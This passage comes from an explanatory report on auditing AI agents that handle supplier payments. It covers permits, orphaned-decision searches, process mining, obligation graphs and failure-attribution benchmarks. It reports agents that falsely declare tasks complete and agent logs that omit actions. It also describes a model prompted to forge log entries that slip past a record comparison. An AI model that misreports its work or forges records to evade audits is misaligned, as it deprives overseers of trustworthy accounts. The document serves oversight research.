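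In one example, three versions of an email request differ only in field order, a stray space and an empty field, so they all get the same hash once converted to the standard form. The system also uses the hash to avoid carrying out an action twice. If two monthly payments to the same supplier had identical contents, it could treat the second as a duplicate, so each instruction should include its invoice number. The company must also choose which facts to hash. If it leaves out the supplier's account record, a change there won't invalidate the permit, but if it includes the whole supplier database, an unrelated change could block the payment.

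On one computer, the median time for a decision was 2.24 milliseconds, not counting time spent waiting for a person. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a million duplicate requests caused no double execution. Fatmi developed the system and ran these tests himself. By the paper's formula, however, 0.07% of attempts in normal operation went ahead without a valid permit, which conflicts with the other results. Fatmi attributes this to faults and malformed requests introduced on purpose, but if the system rejected those requests, the formula should not have counted them as executions.

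Like any approval step, the permit gives no protection if the payment agent also has its own bank credentials.

### Correct actions that rest on the wrong authority

A payment can go to the right supplier, for the right amount, on the basis of a rule that expired last year. Nobody loses money this time, but the same rule could later justify a payment the company no longer allows. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) therefore measures the authority behind an action separately from its result. The agent should cite only documents that actually govern the decision, and when the decision needs all of those documents, the agent should cite all of them.

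He tested this with five invented company decisions and 13 documents, including drafts, expired waivers and policies for other situations. A small language model, Phi-4, handled each case three times. One version searched the documents, chose an action and cited the authority for it in a single answer. When the model flagged a need for guidance, a second version used a separate step to decide which documents applied. A third always used that step.

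| Version | Correct actions | Runs that cited a document without authority |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Separate step when flagged | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Separate step always | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

A test that checked only the actions would have given all three versions full marks. The six errors came from the same two decisions in every run. No document governed either decision, so the agent should have cited nothing, but it cited irrelevant rules or a research note. A record needs a way to show that no rule applied, or an agent may fill the authority field with whatever it found. The extra step increased the number of model calls by 20% to 37%.

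Salas also tested false reports of completion. In three runs of a supplier registration task, an agent reviewed its own plan and then declared the work complete without the required evidence for a data protection agreement. A version that checked the evidence left the task open all three times.

Recording the version of each rule also reduces the work that must be repeated after a rule changes. When Salas changed one privacy rule, the system with recorded dependencies repeated only the one affected task in each of three runs, while the comparison system repeated all six. Both ended with up-to-date results.

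These are small tests that he wrote for his own system, and another of his tests failed badly. In that test, a rule meant to block incomplete cases was applied to 30 cases prepared without seeing the rule. It blocked all 30, including seven that the reviewers judged complete. A company should therefore try its list of required fields on cases from other departments before letting a missing field stop a payment.

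### Privacy, cost and how much to keep

The fields that explain a decision best are often the most sensitive. A copy of the approver's screen may contain names, bank details and private messages, and the time she spent on each payment is information about her as an employee. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that personal data should be limited to what a purpose requires. They mention redaction, encryption and restricted access as possible remedies, but have not shown which remedies keep the records good enough for an audit.

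The company's list of rules can help it decide what to leave out as well as what to record. The company has little reason to keep a field that no rule requires and no owner needs to explain a decision. It has reason to keep the account number and the message that changed it, but perhaps not the rest of the planning agent's correspondence with the supplier.

The company can also keep sensitive content outside the chain. The permanent entry contains only a hash of the screen, while a separate store holds the copy under tighter access and an earlier deletion date. While the copy exists, the hash shows whether anyone has altered it. After deletion the chain remains valid, but nobody can recover what the approver saw. A plain hash protects short data such as an account number poorly, because someone can hash every plausible number and compare the results. The company can prevent this by adding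 a long random value before hashing and storing that value separately.

Brömme notes that immediately sending each hash to an outside service gives precise timing, but increases costs and reveals more about the company's activity. Sending one combined hash for a batch is cheaper and reveals less, but leaves a longer period in which changes might go unnoticed. He recommends always recording approvals, refusals, privileged tool calls and exceptions to policy, and recording other messages according to risk. For small payments under a standing rule, the company could record the rule, the amount, the account and the bank's reference, and keep screen copies only for payments that a person approved.

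### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

A chain that crosses several products is easier to rebuild if the products use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, is developing such names for AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it belongs to. But none of the required or recommended fields for creating or calling an agent identifies an owner, an approver or the authority used.

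OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording the text of messages optional. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version, lists privacy and data volume among the reasons for letting users turn this recording off. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore have a trace of every call but not the content that would explain the decision.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Older software keeps using the old names by default, so a search for the new name can miss part of a chain. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release from that repository, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026),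 a post on the vendor TrueFoundry's website.

A company can use the conventions for technical traces now if it records which version each product follows. It has to add its own fields for the decision identifier and version, parent decision, owner, approver, authority and proof of completion. It also has to check that every agent and vendor in the chain passes the identifiers on.

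## Searching the records for orphaned decisions

When a supplier payment is approved but never made, the approval system looks normal and the bank has no record of the payment. An auditor can find the fault only by comparing the two sets of records, and can do this for every decision in a given period. The example here covers a month of supplier payments, but the method works for any effect that an outside system records, such as sent emails or deleted files.

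### The search as an algorithm

Before opening the records, the auditor should define what counts as a break in a decision chain. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves every payment" specifies none of these. The auditor has to add, for example, that the claim covers October, that version 12 of the payment rules applies, and that the approval system and the bank supply the records.

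The search then has eight steps.

1. List the proposals, the answers and the payments, each from a separate source: the store of requests, the approval system and the bank. Add the register of owners, with the dates on which each person held the role.
2. Join the lists by decision identifier and version. Let each approval cover only the payments it allows, which is normally one. Where an identifier is missing, compare the amount, account and date, and mark the match as probable.
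3. Follow each proposal forward to an answer, and each approval forward to a payment. A refused proposal should lead to no payment.
4. Follow each payment backward to an earlier approval of the same amount and account, then to the proposal, and through the delegations to a person who owned the task that day.
5. Apply the deadlines. A missing step is pending before its deadline and overdue after it.
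6. Look for harmless explanations, such as a payment in two instalments. If the record that would settle a case is missing, mark the case "unknown".
7. Put each remaining break in one class. Some payments have neither an approval nor an owner, so the auditor needs an order of priority to avoid counting them twice. Here a missing approval comes first.
8. Give each break to a named person, with a date for the reply.

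The records have to be searched in both directions, because each direction misses breaks that the other finds. The person named in the last step has to resolve the break but may have had no part in causing it.

Someone also has to make sure the identifiers survive from one system to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this duty to whoever operates the orchestration layer. For the supplier payments, that is the payments manager, who owns the orchestrator. Somebody else should run the search, because it tests the manager's system.

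### Why the agents' own log is the wrong starting point

In ordinary business software, an event log is good evidence because the system records it automatically and independently of the person being audited, as Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi point out in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*. An agent's log often lacks this independence because the software that runs the agent usually writes the log too.

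Zhao proves that such a log cannot confirm that every action was approved. The agents' logs could be identical for two months even if every payment in the first month was approved and, in the second, an agent also made an unapproved payment and left it out of the log. Any test that reads only the log, signed or not, gives the same result for both months, so it cannot certify the first without wrongly certifying the second.

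Disproving the claim is easier. A single payment on the bank's list with no matching approval is enough, provided the approval system's records for the period are complete. If part of the approval log is lost, the approval may have been in that part, so the correct finding is "unknown".

Zhao illustrates these findings with invented records of an agent that emails documents. A person must use the company's authorisation server to approve each external email with an attachment, and the mail gateway logs every delivery. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval, so the email broke the rule. For another, the server's log is lost, so nobody can tell whether the email broke the rule. The gateway also logged four emails, but the agent's signed log has only three. The auditor cannot be sure that the agent sent the fourth,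 because a person may have used the same account.

Such gaps occur in real agent software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. In 19 of 28 runs, the coding agent SWE-agent saved records that lacked tool calls its model had requested. For example, when the model requested several calls at once, the software rejected them and recorded neither the request nor the rejection.

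Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the agent software and checked each record against the other. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. People who had only the agent's record to read did much worse. In a separate set of runs, panels of three flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. A company should therefore use a program to join its lists and reserve human effort for the breaks it finds.

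### A worked audit of 1,000 proposals

In October, the company's agents propose 1,000 payments. Managers approve 820, refuse 130 and leave 50 undecided. The bank's list shows 809 payments.

The auditor begins with the proposals. Of the 50 undecided ones, 45 are still within the deadline and 5 are overdue. Of the 820 approvals, 800 match a payment. Of the other 20, 12 are still within the deadline and 8 are overdue. Of the 130 refusals, 127 led to no payment, but the bank paid the other 3.

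Next, the auditor works back from the 809 payments. Of these, 800 trace back to an approval and 3 to a refusal, while 6 match no proposal. The auditor then looks for the owner of each of the 800 approved payments and finds none for 28. All 28 went through a payment agent whose owner left the company mid-month.

| Break | Number | Search that finds it | Who must resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer by the deadline | 5 | Forward | The approver's deputy |
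| Approved, but not paid by the deadline | 8 | Forward | The payments manager |
| Paid after a refusal | 3 | Both | The payments manager |
| Paid without a proposal | 6 | Backward | The treasury manager |
| Approved and paid, but with no owner | 28 | Backward | The head of accounts |
| Total | 50 | | |

The 1,000 proposals and the 6 payments without a proposal make 1,006 decisions in total. Of these, 50 (5.0%) are orphaned. The other 956 are 772 payments with a complete chain, 127 refusals that held and 57 decisions still within their deadlines.

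The auditor can also report that 772 of the 809 payments, or 95.4%, have a complete chain. This figure measures the share of payments that can be accounted for, whereas the 5.0% measures the share of decisions that went wrong. The two add up to almost 100% only by chance. The payment figure leaves out the 13 overdue proposals and approvals, because they never reached the bank.

The distinction would be clearer if the framework had also lost 100 of the 772 good payments after approval. The bank would then show 709 payments, 672 of them with a complete chain, so the payment figure would fall only from 95.4% to 94.8%. But orphaned decisions would triple to 150, or 14.9% of all decisions. A finance director worried about theft needs the payment figure, while suppliers waiting for their money would care more about the orphaned decisions.

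If the 6 payments without a proposal had bypassed the logger, the agents' log would show only the other 803. An auditor who started from that log would report 772 of 803, or 96.1%. This result would look better only because it left out the payments that most need investigation.

The counts do not measure how serious each problem is either. The 28 payments without an owner went to the right suppliers, and the head of accounts can appoint a new owner in a day. The 6 payments without a proposal could be thefts, so the treasury manager should find out at once who or what used the bank credentials. If the payment agent had marked any of the 8 unpaid approvals "completed", the auditor would report that false statement too, because other agents may have relied on it.

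### Checking events against a required sequence

A payment can have all its links and still break the rules, for instance if the risk check happened after the approval. Auditors can find such errors with process mining, a set of methods that use event logs to reconstruct how work was done. One of these methods, conformance checking, compares the recorded steps with a required sequence.

Suppose the sequence is propose, check, approve, delegate, pay and reconcile. The program looks for the smallest set of differences between this sequence and the record of each payment. If the record lacks only "approve", the program reports one missing step. If "check" comes after "approve", it reports a step in the wrong place.

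Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2013), in *The case for process mining in auditing*, say that one advantage of the method is that it covers every transaction, not just a sample. Chiu and Jans, in *Process Mining of Event Logs*, searched a complete event log for unusual sequences of steps, employees who performed duties that should be separate, people involved in several possible violations, and problems with timestamps. The check for separate duties would catch a payment that the same account had proposed and approved, which a search for missing links would miss.

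Checking only the outcome would miss such errors. *MANTRA* (2026) explains that a system's final state cannot show whether an agent followed the correct procedure.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapt conformance checking to agents that use tools. Their language can express the rule that every approval must lead to a payment as

G(approve → F pay)

G means "at every point in the record" and F means "at some point from then on". A rule that only requires something to happen eventually has no time limit, so a program can't find a violation until the run has ended. In a payment system that runs all year, the auditor would wait indefinitely, so each step of the search needs a deadline. The opposite rule, that an approval must come before every payment, needs no deadline, and a program can check it before each payment.

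Elkoussy and Perez combine the results into a compliance score, which is one minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. Suppose the rules require prior approval (weight 3), a single payment (weight 2) and a prior risk check (weight 1). A payment without approval then scores 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, and one without a risk check scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The designer chooses the weights. An average over thousands of payments could also hide a few unapproved ones, so the auditor should report the broken rules themselves.

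The two researchers tested seven models on 12 artificial procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. Every model did worst at following the overall order of steps. Blocking a wrong call with a warning improved compliance in five of the seven, but this version of the block let the call through if the agent repeated it. That may be acceptable in arithmetic, but a payment system should keep blocking the call.

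### Tracking unfinished work with an obligation graph

Conformance checking works best when a company knows the required steps in advance. Groups of agents may instead divide a task as they go, so the auditor also needs a current list of the work that remains. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, propose a system called iCORE that keeps such a list and ties it to the agents' recorded actions. It has three parts:

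- The cooperation graph contains the agents' actions and what they produced, such as messages and tool results, with links that show which depended on which.
- The obligation graph contains each piece of work, the agent assigned to it, its links to other work and its status. The eight possible statuses include blocked, submitted and accepted.
- The audit map connects each action to the work it affected and stores the evidence for the change.

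Suppose the obligation "pay invoice 5531" has the status "accepted". The audit map should link this status to an action by the payment agent and to the bank's record. If the company's rules require a bank record and the only evidence is the agent's message "done", iCORE reports unsupported work. If the obligation stays open without progress, it can report a stall. The method could therefore find the 5 undecided proposals and the 8 unpaid approvals among the October payments, provided the company entered them as obligations.

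iCORE also reports assignment defects, but these have little to do with a missing owner. An assignment defect means that another available agent would have done the work better by more than a set margin, which was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the experiments. The assignees are agents, and the score depends on estimates of their success, speed, cost or risk. A payment assigned to the best agent has no assignment defect even if no person answers for it, so this test would miss all 28 payments without an owner. It could also flag a payment whose human owner is known, because a more reliable agent was free.

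Zhang and colleagues tested the system on six small artificial tasks, each with three agents. In 540 runs, a simple neural network chose the agents' actions. In another 108 runs, which covered three of the tasks, a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, chose them. Many runs contained deliberate faults, such as missing evidence, poor assignments and delays.

The table gives each monitor's F1 score for detecting the two kinds of defect. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. The first number in each pair is for the neural network and the second is for the language model.

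| Monitor | Unsupported work | Poor assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the interactions | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0 / 0 |
| Sees only the obligations | 0 / 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Judges the trace of events | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Sees all three parts of iCORE | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Zhang and colleagues define both defects in terms of the information in iCORE, so a monitor that reads all of it should find every one. The more useful result is that each graph alone missed one kind of defect completely. The judge is also a weak comparison in the first set of runs, because a program that chose partly at random took the place of a language model.

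When iCORE only detected problems, the agents performed exactly as well as they did without a monitor. When it also returned a diagnosis and checked the proposed repair, the share of required work done correctly rose from 0.638 to 0.789 with the neural network and from 0.356 to 0.667 with the language model. The best monitor without the full iCORE record reached 0.671 and 0.495, respectively. These gains may not carry over to real payment agents, because the language model only chose from a list of prepared actions.

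Another test shows how much iCORE depends on good evidence. When the program that checks results accepted wrong ones 65% of the time, the share of correct work fell from 1.000 to 0.704, but iCORE's own quality score barely moved, from 0.818 to 0.812. An auditor who relied on the score would have missed the problem. An auditor who relied on the graphs would likewise miss payments made outside the system, since the 6 without a proposal would appear in neither graph. A company can use an obligation graph to track unfinished work, but it still has to compare the graph with the bank's list.

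### Ruling out false alarms

Some apparent breaks have a harmless cause. Retries are a common source of confusion, and Nian and colleagues note that existing tools often record them poorly or not at all.

| Cause | Apparent break | Check | What a careless exception would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Two payment requests for one approval | Count the bank's transactions, not the requests | A real double payment |
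| Split payment | Transfers of €10,000 and €8,400, but no approval for either amount | Add up all transfers with the same decision identifier | An instalment that nobody approved |
| Merged tasks | A proposal with no answer, because the orchestrator combined it with another | Follow the recorded link to the remaining proposal | A proposal that an agent closed to avoid a refusal |
| Clock error | A payment two minutes before its approval | Measure the difference between the two systems' clocks | An approval given after the payment |

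To handle retries, Brömme counts several observations of the same expected event once and checks separately whether they agree. If the bank actually paid twice, no approval remains to cover the second payment, so it is a break.

Split and merged payments cause problems because many programs treat every event as part of one case. *Object-Centric Conformance Alignments with Synchronization (Extended Version)* (2023) explains that results become misleading when one event concerns several objects, such as a transfer that pays three invoices. Its method tracks each object and its relations to the others. Liss, Adams and van der Aalst (2023), in *Object-Centric Alignments*, built a similar check and found that it gave better insight into such processes, but they still need to make it faster for larger ones. A company with simple payments may need only a table that links each transfer to its invoices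 and lists the amount for each.

The rules for exceptions can strongly affect the result. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions named beforehand, but only 1 after the researchers read the records and added more exceptions. The second figure makes the comparison look more reliable than it is, because the researchers had already seen the cases they excused. An auditor should therefore develop the exceptions on September's records and apply them unchanged to October's.

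Loose matching also helps an attacker hide false entries. Dai and colleagues asked a model that knew the rules to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only that the sentence existed somewhere in the outside record. A stricter version, which let each outside entry match only once, stopped every attempt in the next round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one agent. The equivalent rule for payments is that an approval for one payment cannot cover a second.

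When real breaks are rare, even a low error rate can make most flags false alarms. If the program wrongly flags 3% of sound decisions, the October audit would have about 29 false alarms along with the 50 real breaks. If only 5 decisions were orphaned, it would have about 30 false alarms. Staff who find that six out of seven flags are harmless may stop investigating them.

An auditor can measure these errors by testing the search on a copy of the records. Zhao, who has not yet tested the method, suggests planting known violations, deleting some fields and records, and counting the correct verdicts, the correct "unknown" results and the false accusations. If a search finds every planted violation but never returns "unknown", its verdicts are probably guesses when evidence is missing.

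### Sampling when a full check costs too much

Joining lists by identifier takes little work, so a company can usually do it for every payment. Reading invoices and interviewing approvers takes much longer, so an auditor may want to do this only for a sample of the cases that the program flags. Reviewing only flagged cases can't reveal a fault that the program was not designed to find, so the auditor should also review a small random sample of cases that passed.

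If the company can't join the full lists, it has to choose which list to sample. A sample of proposals can't include the 6 payments that had no proposal. A random sample of 100 from the bank's 809 payments would include at least one of those 6 about 55% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample about 320 for a 95% chance. To find approved payments that were never made, the auditor has to sample the approvals.

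Finding no problems in a sample leaves as much doubt as finding none in a test. If 100 randomly chosen payments all have an approval, as many as 30 of the 809 could still lack one. The auditor can reduce this risk by checking all large payments and all changed accounts, and sampling only the rest.

### Continuous and periodic audits

How often to search depends on how quickly a break causes harm. Nian and colleagues measure the delay between a violation and the audit finding it, which they call audit detection latency. If breaks occur evenly through the month and the company searches at the end of it, the average delay is about 15 days. A daily search reduces this to about 12 hours, which gives the company a better chance of recovering stolen money.

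Frequent checks are most useful in the backward search, because an unapproved payment is already a break when it reaches the bank's list. An unpaid approval becomes a break only when its deadline passes, so if managers allow three days for payment, checking for unpaid approvals every hour instead of every day brings little benefit.

Continuous searches also produce more false alarms. The bank's entry may arrive before the approval system sends its own, so a valid payment briefly appears to have no approval. The program can wait an hour before reporting such a case, but it should immediately report a payment made after a refusal. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* describes large numbers of false alarms as a critical obstacle to continuous auditing, so a company should test the search on past records before sending alerts to staff.

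A person has to confirm that the listed owners still hold their roles, review every exception that hid an apparent break, and look for new ways to make payments that the search does not yet cover. These checks suit a monthly or quarterly audit. In the October example, a weekly comparison of the owner register with the staff list would have revealed the owner's departure within days, before all 28 payments had gone through.

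## Finding the source of a failure when records are missing or disputed

Records can show that the bank paid the wrong account without showing how it happened. Suppose the manager approved a payment of €18,400 to the supplier's account, which ends in 4471, but the money went to an account ending in 9926. According to the payment agent's log, it sent the right number to the vendor's transfer agent. The vendor says the instruction arrived with the wrong number, but its log for that hour is missing.

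The auditor has three questions to answer, and the answers may point to different parties.

- Which agent produced the wrong number? The transfer agent may have written 9926 in the bank instruction, or may only have passed on what it received.
- Which step caused the failure? This is a step that, if done correctly, would have prevented the wrong payment. It could be a missing check, for example if the payment agent never compared the vendor's confirmation with the approved account.
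- Who is to blame? This depends on who had a duty and failed to fulfil it. If an engineer switched off that comparison to save time, she may be more to blame than whoever runs the transfer agent.

### Asking a language model to find the faulty step

If the log is complete, a company can give it to a language model and ask which agent and which step caused the failure, a method called automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this method, Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. Three experts labelled each log with the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

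The labels are themselves uncertain. The experts spent about 84 hours on them, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers, which they then discussed until they agreed. The definition also counts only the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. If a planning agent copies a false account number and a risk agent fails to check it, correcting either mistake would stop the payment, but the benchmark counts only the planning agent's. A company deciding which check to fix may care more about the risk agent's mistake.

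The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly narrowing the log to the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best at finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the right step in only about 9% of cases. Reading step by step was best at finding the step, with 14.2% accuracy, and found the right agent in about 32% of cases. Random guessing would find the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so even the best method was barely better than chance at finding the step.

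Two studies report higher scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically for attribution and tested it on another benchmark, TracerTraj.

| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, average of short and long logs | GPT-4o, best method for each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
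| Who&When, short logs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones, both slightly better than Claude Opus 5. These differences mean little because the percentages suggest small test sets of about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. With 28 logs, a score of 35.7% could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 21% to 54%. ASCon's scores can't be compared with these because the logs differ, but on TracerTraj it clearly beat the general models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found the step in 32.7% of cases.

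Zheng and colleagues also argue that models contain more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small model, and it found the step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifier learned from labelled failures, unlike the prompted model, so some of the gain may come from learning where errors usually occur in this benchmark.

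Even the best of these scores is too low to settle a dispute over one payment. These methods are more useful for finding leads across many failures. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that failed most often in one system, although they were often wrong about individual cases. On the long logs, the method that reads the whole log at once came within five steps of the error 43% of the time. A company could use such results to decide which part of a log a person should read first.

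### Certified records and graded responsibility in Audita

A method that identifies one agent as the source of a failure is a poor fit when the failure arises from how agents interact. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) cite the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that much failure comes from coordination between agents and not from a single model. Their own experiments with school maths problems also support this. Three solver agents proposed answers, and an aggregator combined them under a stated rule. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator contributed to the wrong result.

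Audita is their system for dividing responsibility in such cases. It starts from a signed log and adds two fields to every message. One lists the earlier messages its author acted on, and the other states the message's intended effect. If the vendor's transfer agent had used this format, its instruction to the bank would refer to the exact message it received from the payment agent, and the auditor could look up which account number that message contained.

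For a wrong payment, the analysis would go through five steps.

1. Define the bad outcome, such as "the bank paid an account that nobody approved", and follow the references back from it to collect every message that led there.
2. Discard commands that had no effect on the outcome. If the bank rejected a duplicate instruction, that instruction was not a cause.
3. Look for the smallest sets of actions that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different. An action that somebody should have taken and did not, such as stopping the payment, can also be a cause.
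4. Rerun the system with those actions changed, and report a cause only if the outcome becomes less likely.
5. Compare each party's conduct with a list of duties that the company registered beforehand. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and also contributed to the outcome.

The third step gives each party a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

ρ = 1 / (|X*| + |W*|)

X* is the set of actions that would have to change, and W* is the set of other events that the calculation has to hold fixed. A party's degree is the highest degree given by any set that includes one of its actions.

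Suppose two agents approve a forged invoice at the same time. If the payment needs both approvals, changing either one would have stopped it. X* then contains one action, W* is empty, and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. If one approval is enough, both would have to change to stop the payment, so each agent has a degree of 1/2. Under Jiang and Naumov's stricter test, nobody is responsible in the second case. The degrees don't have to add up to 1.

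Du and Chen separate causing an outcome from being culpable for it because an attacker can make an innocent party a real cause. For example, an attacker could make a compromised payment agent steal money only when the risk agent reports no objection. The theft then depends on the risk agent's report, even if that report was correct. Under Audita, the risk agent would have a high degree of responsibility but would not be culpable, because it breached no duty. In 600 simulated attacks like this, the innocent party was always a full cause and was never found culpable.

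Under this protection, Audita also clears a risk agent that follows every rule but misses a forgery, so the analysis can end with nobody to blame. Du and Chen prove that whenever rule-following agents can make mistakes, no standard that relies only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. The finding of culpability also depends heavily on the registered duties. Changing the standard but not the facts reversed the finding in 69.8% of cases. The company therefore has to settle the duties before a failure, or the parties will argue about them afterwards.

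### How well Audita worked in tests

Du and Chen scored each method by the difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones, so a lower score is better. On the maths problems, the version of Audita without access to the correct answers scored 0.159. A language model asked to name the culprit scored 0.589. The strongest alternative, which divides responsibility by each agent's average contribution, scored 0.223.

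Another test used a set of simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident reports. Audita made no errors on the set's five types of accident. In a further 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita named nobody, while the language models always named someone, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

These scores favour Audita because Du and Chen defined true responsibility with the same theory of causation that Audita applies. A perfect score shows that the system calculates what it is supposed to, but a human investigator might divide the responsibility differently. A method that can name only one culprit also loses points whenever two parties are responsible. The result on accidents without a culprit is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on how to divide responsibility between several parties.

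The tests with damaged records are the most relevant to the vendor's missing log. When an attacker forged entries in an unsigned copy of the records, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 attempts, but forgeries did not change the result when the records were signed. Audita can't prevent deletion, but when messages are missing it reports a range of possible degrees instead of a single number. In 450 deletion tests, this range always included the true degree, and Audita identified the author of every missing message. If the vendor had deleted its messages, the gap would therefore be visible and would not clear the vendor.

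All of this depends on three assumptions:

- The company can rerun the system exactly. This requires a fixed model version and settings, which hosted commercial models often do not provide. Without them, repeated runs give only a statistical estimate.
- Agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita did not shift it to anyone innocent.
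- Nobody steals the signing keys.

The exact calculation also becomes slow, because each additional possible cause doubles the work. With about eight, it takes a second.

A company cannot add these features after a failure. On the Who&When logs, which are unsigned and cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases. Ordinary prompts with the same language model found it in 41.3% to 51.1%. Audita would help with the disputed payment only if both the company and the vendor had installed it beforehand.

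### When the auditor has only the agents' own reports

Companies that share a chain of agents may exchange only short reports and keep their full logs private. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested what an auditing model can learn from such reports. In the simulation, six agents handled an order from raw material to shop. After its step, each agent reported whether it had noticed a problem and where it thought the problem began. Arslan introduced a defect, such as a missing certificate, at one of the first five steps in half of the runs and left the other half without one.

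The auditing model, Qwen3-30B, named no culprit in 7,996 clean runs in which every agent stayed silent. When an agent had raised a false alarm in a clean run, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of 2,868 runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% of 281 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Both figures describe the same auditor's response to reports from different agents.

The higher percentage does not mean more innocent parties were accused overall. Each set had about 28,800 clean runs. The Claude agents raised a false alarm in about 1% of them and the GPT agents in about 10%. If the auditor never accuses anyone when all agents are silent, it accuses an innocent party in roughly 0.6% of all clean runs with the Claude agents and 3.4% with the GPT agents.

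Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly passes on accusations and does little to check them. The results after false alarms support this. The 7,996 silent runs are weaker evidence because they had no defect, so accusing nobody was correct. A better test would count how often the auditor finds a real defect that no agent reported, which the main results do not show separately.

The wording of the question also mattered. When an earlier prompt told the auditor that a defect existed, the auditor reported one in 62.3% and 83.3% of the clean, silent runs. An investigator should therefore ask whether anything went wrong before asking who caused it.

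### Removing the agents' conclusions

To find out why the auditor repeated the agents' mistakes, Arslan deleted from their reports the step where they suspected the problem had begun. The auditor still saw the rest of the reports, including the agents' observations. The table shows how often it found the true origin of a real defect. The agents' suggestions count as correct if at least one agent named the right step.

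| Agents | Their suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% |

When given wrong suggestions, the auditor scored well below the 20% it would have reached by guessing. Because only the suggestions differed between the two versions of the reports, they must have caused a large part of the error. Arslan repeated the comparison with both versions mixed together, in case the auditing service had changed between the two runs, and got nearly the same results.

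Relying on the reports was also a problem. When the auditor read the original documents instead, it found the origin in 60.3% of the cases where the GPT agents had been wrong and 69.4% of those where the Claude agents had been wrong. An investigator who can obtain the documents should use them, even if the reports look thorough.

Removing the suggestions lowers accuracy when they are correct. Based on the figures in the table, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the suggestions are wrong. The GPT agents were wrong in 59.5% of cases, well above that level. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27%, and removing their suggestions made almost no difference overall. A company can estimate its own agents' error rate from past failures whose cause it already knows.

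Wrong suggestions from the GPT agents also made stronger auditors less accurate. GPT-5 found the origin of the failure in 5.0% of cases with these suggestions and 28.1% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% of cases with them and 52.5% without them.

Arslan repeated the experiment in a second domain, a chain of six software vendors that build, test and release a program. Removing wrong suggestions raised accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5% with the GPT agents, and from 11.5% to 72.6% with the Claude agents. Removing correct suggestions did not clearly lower accuracy. The estimates were a loss of 1.7 points and a gain of 4.0, but the first is uncertain enough that the true loss could be nearly 14 points. Arslan attributes this result to the software reports, which contained enough other evidence for the auditor to find the origin without help.

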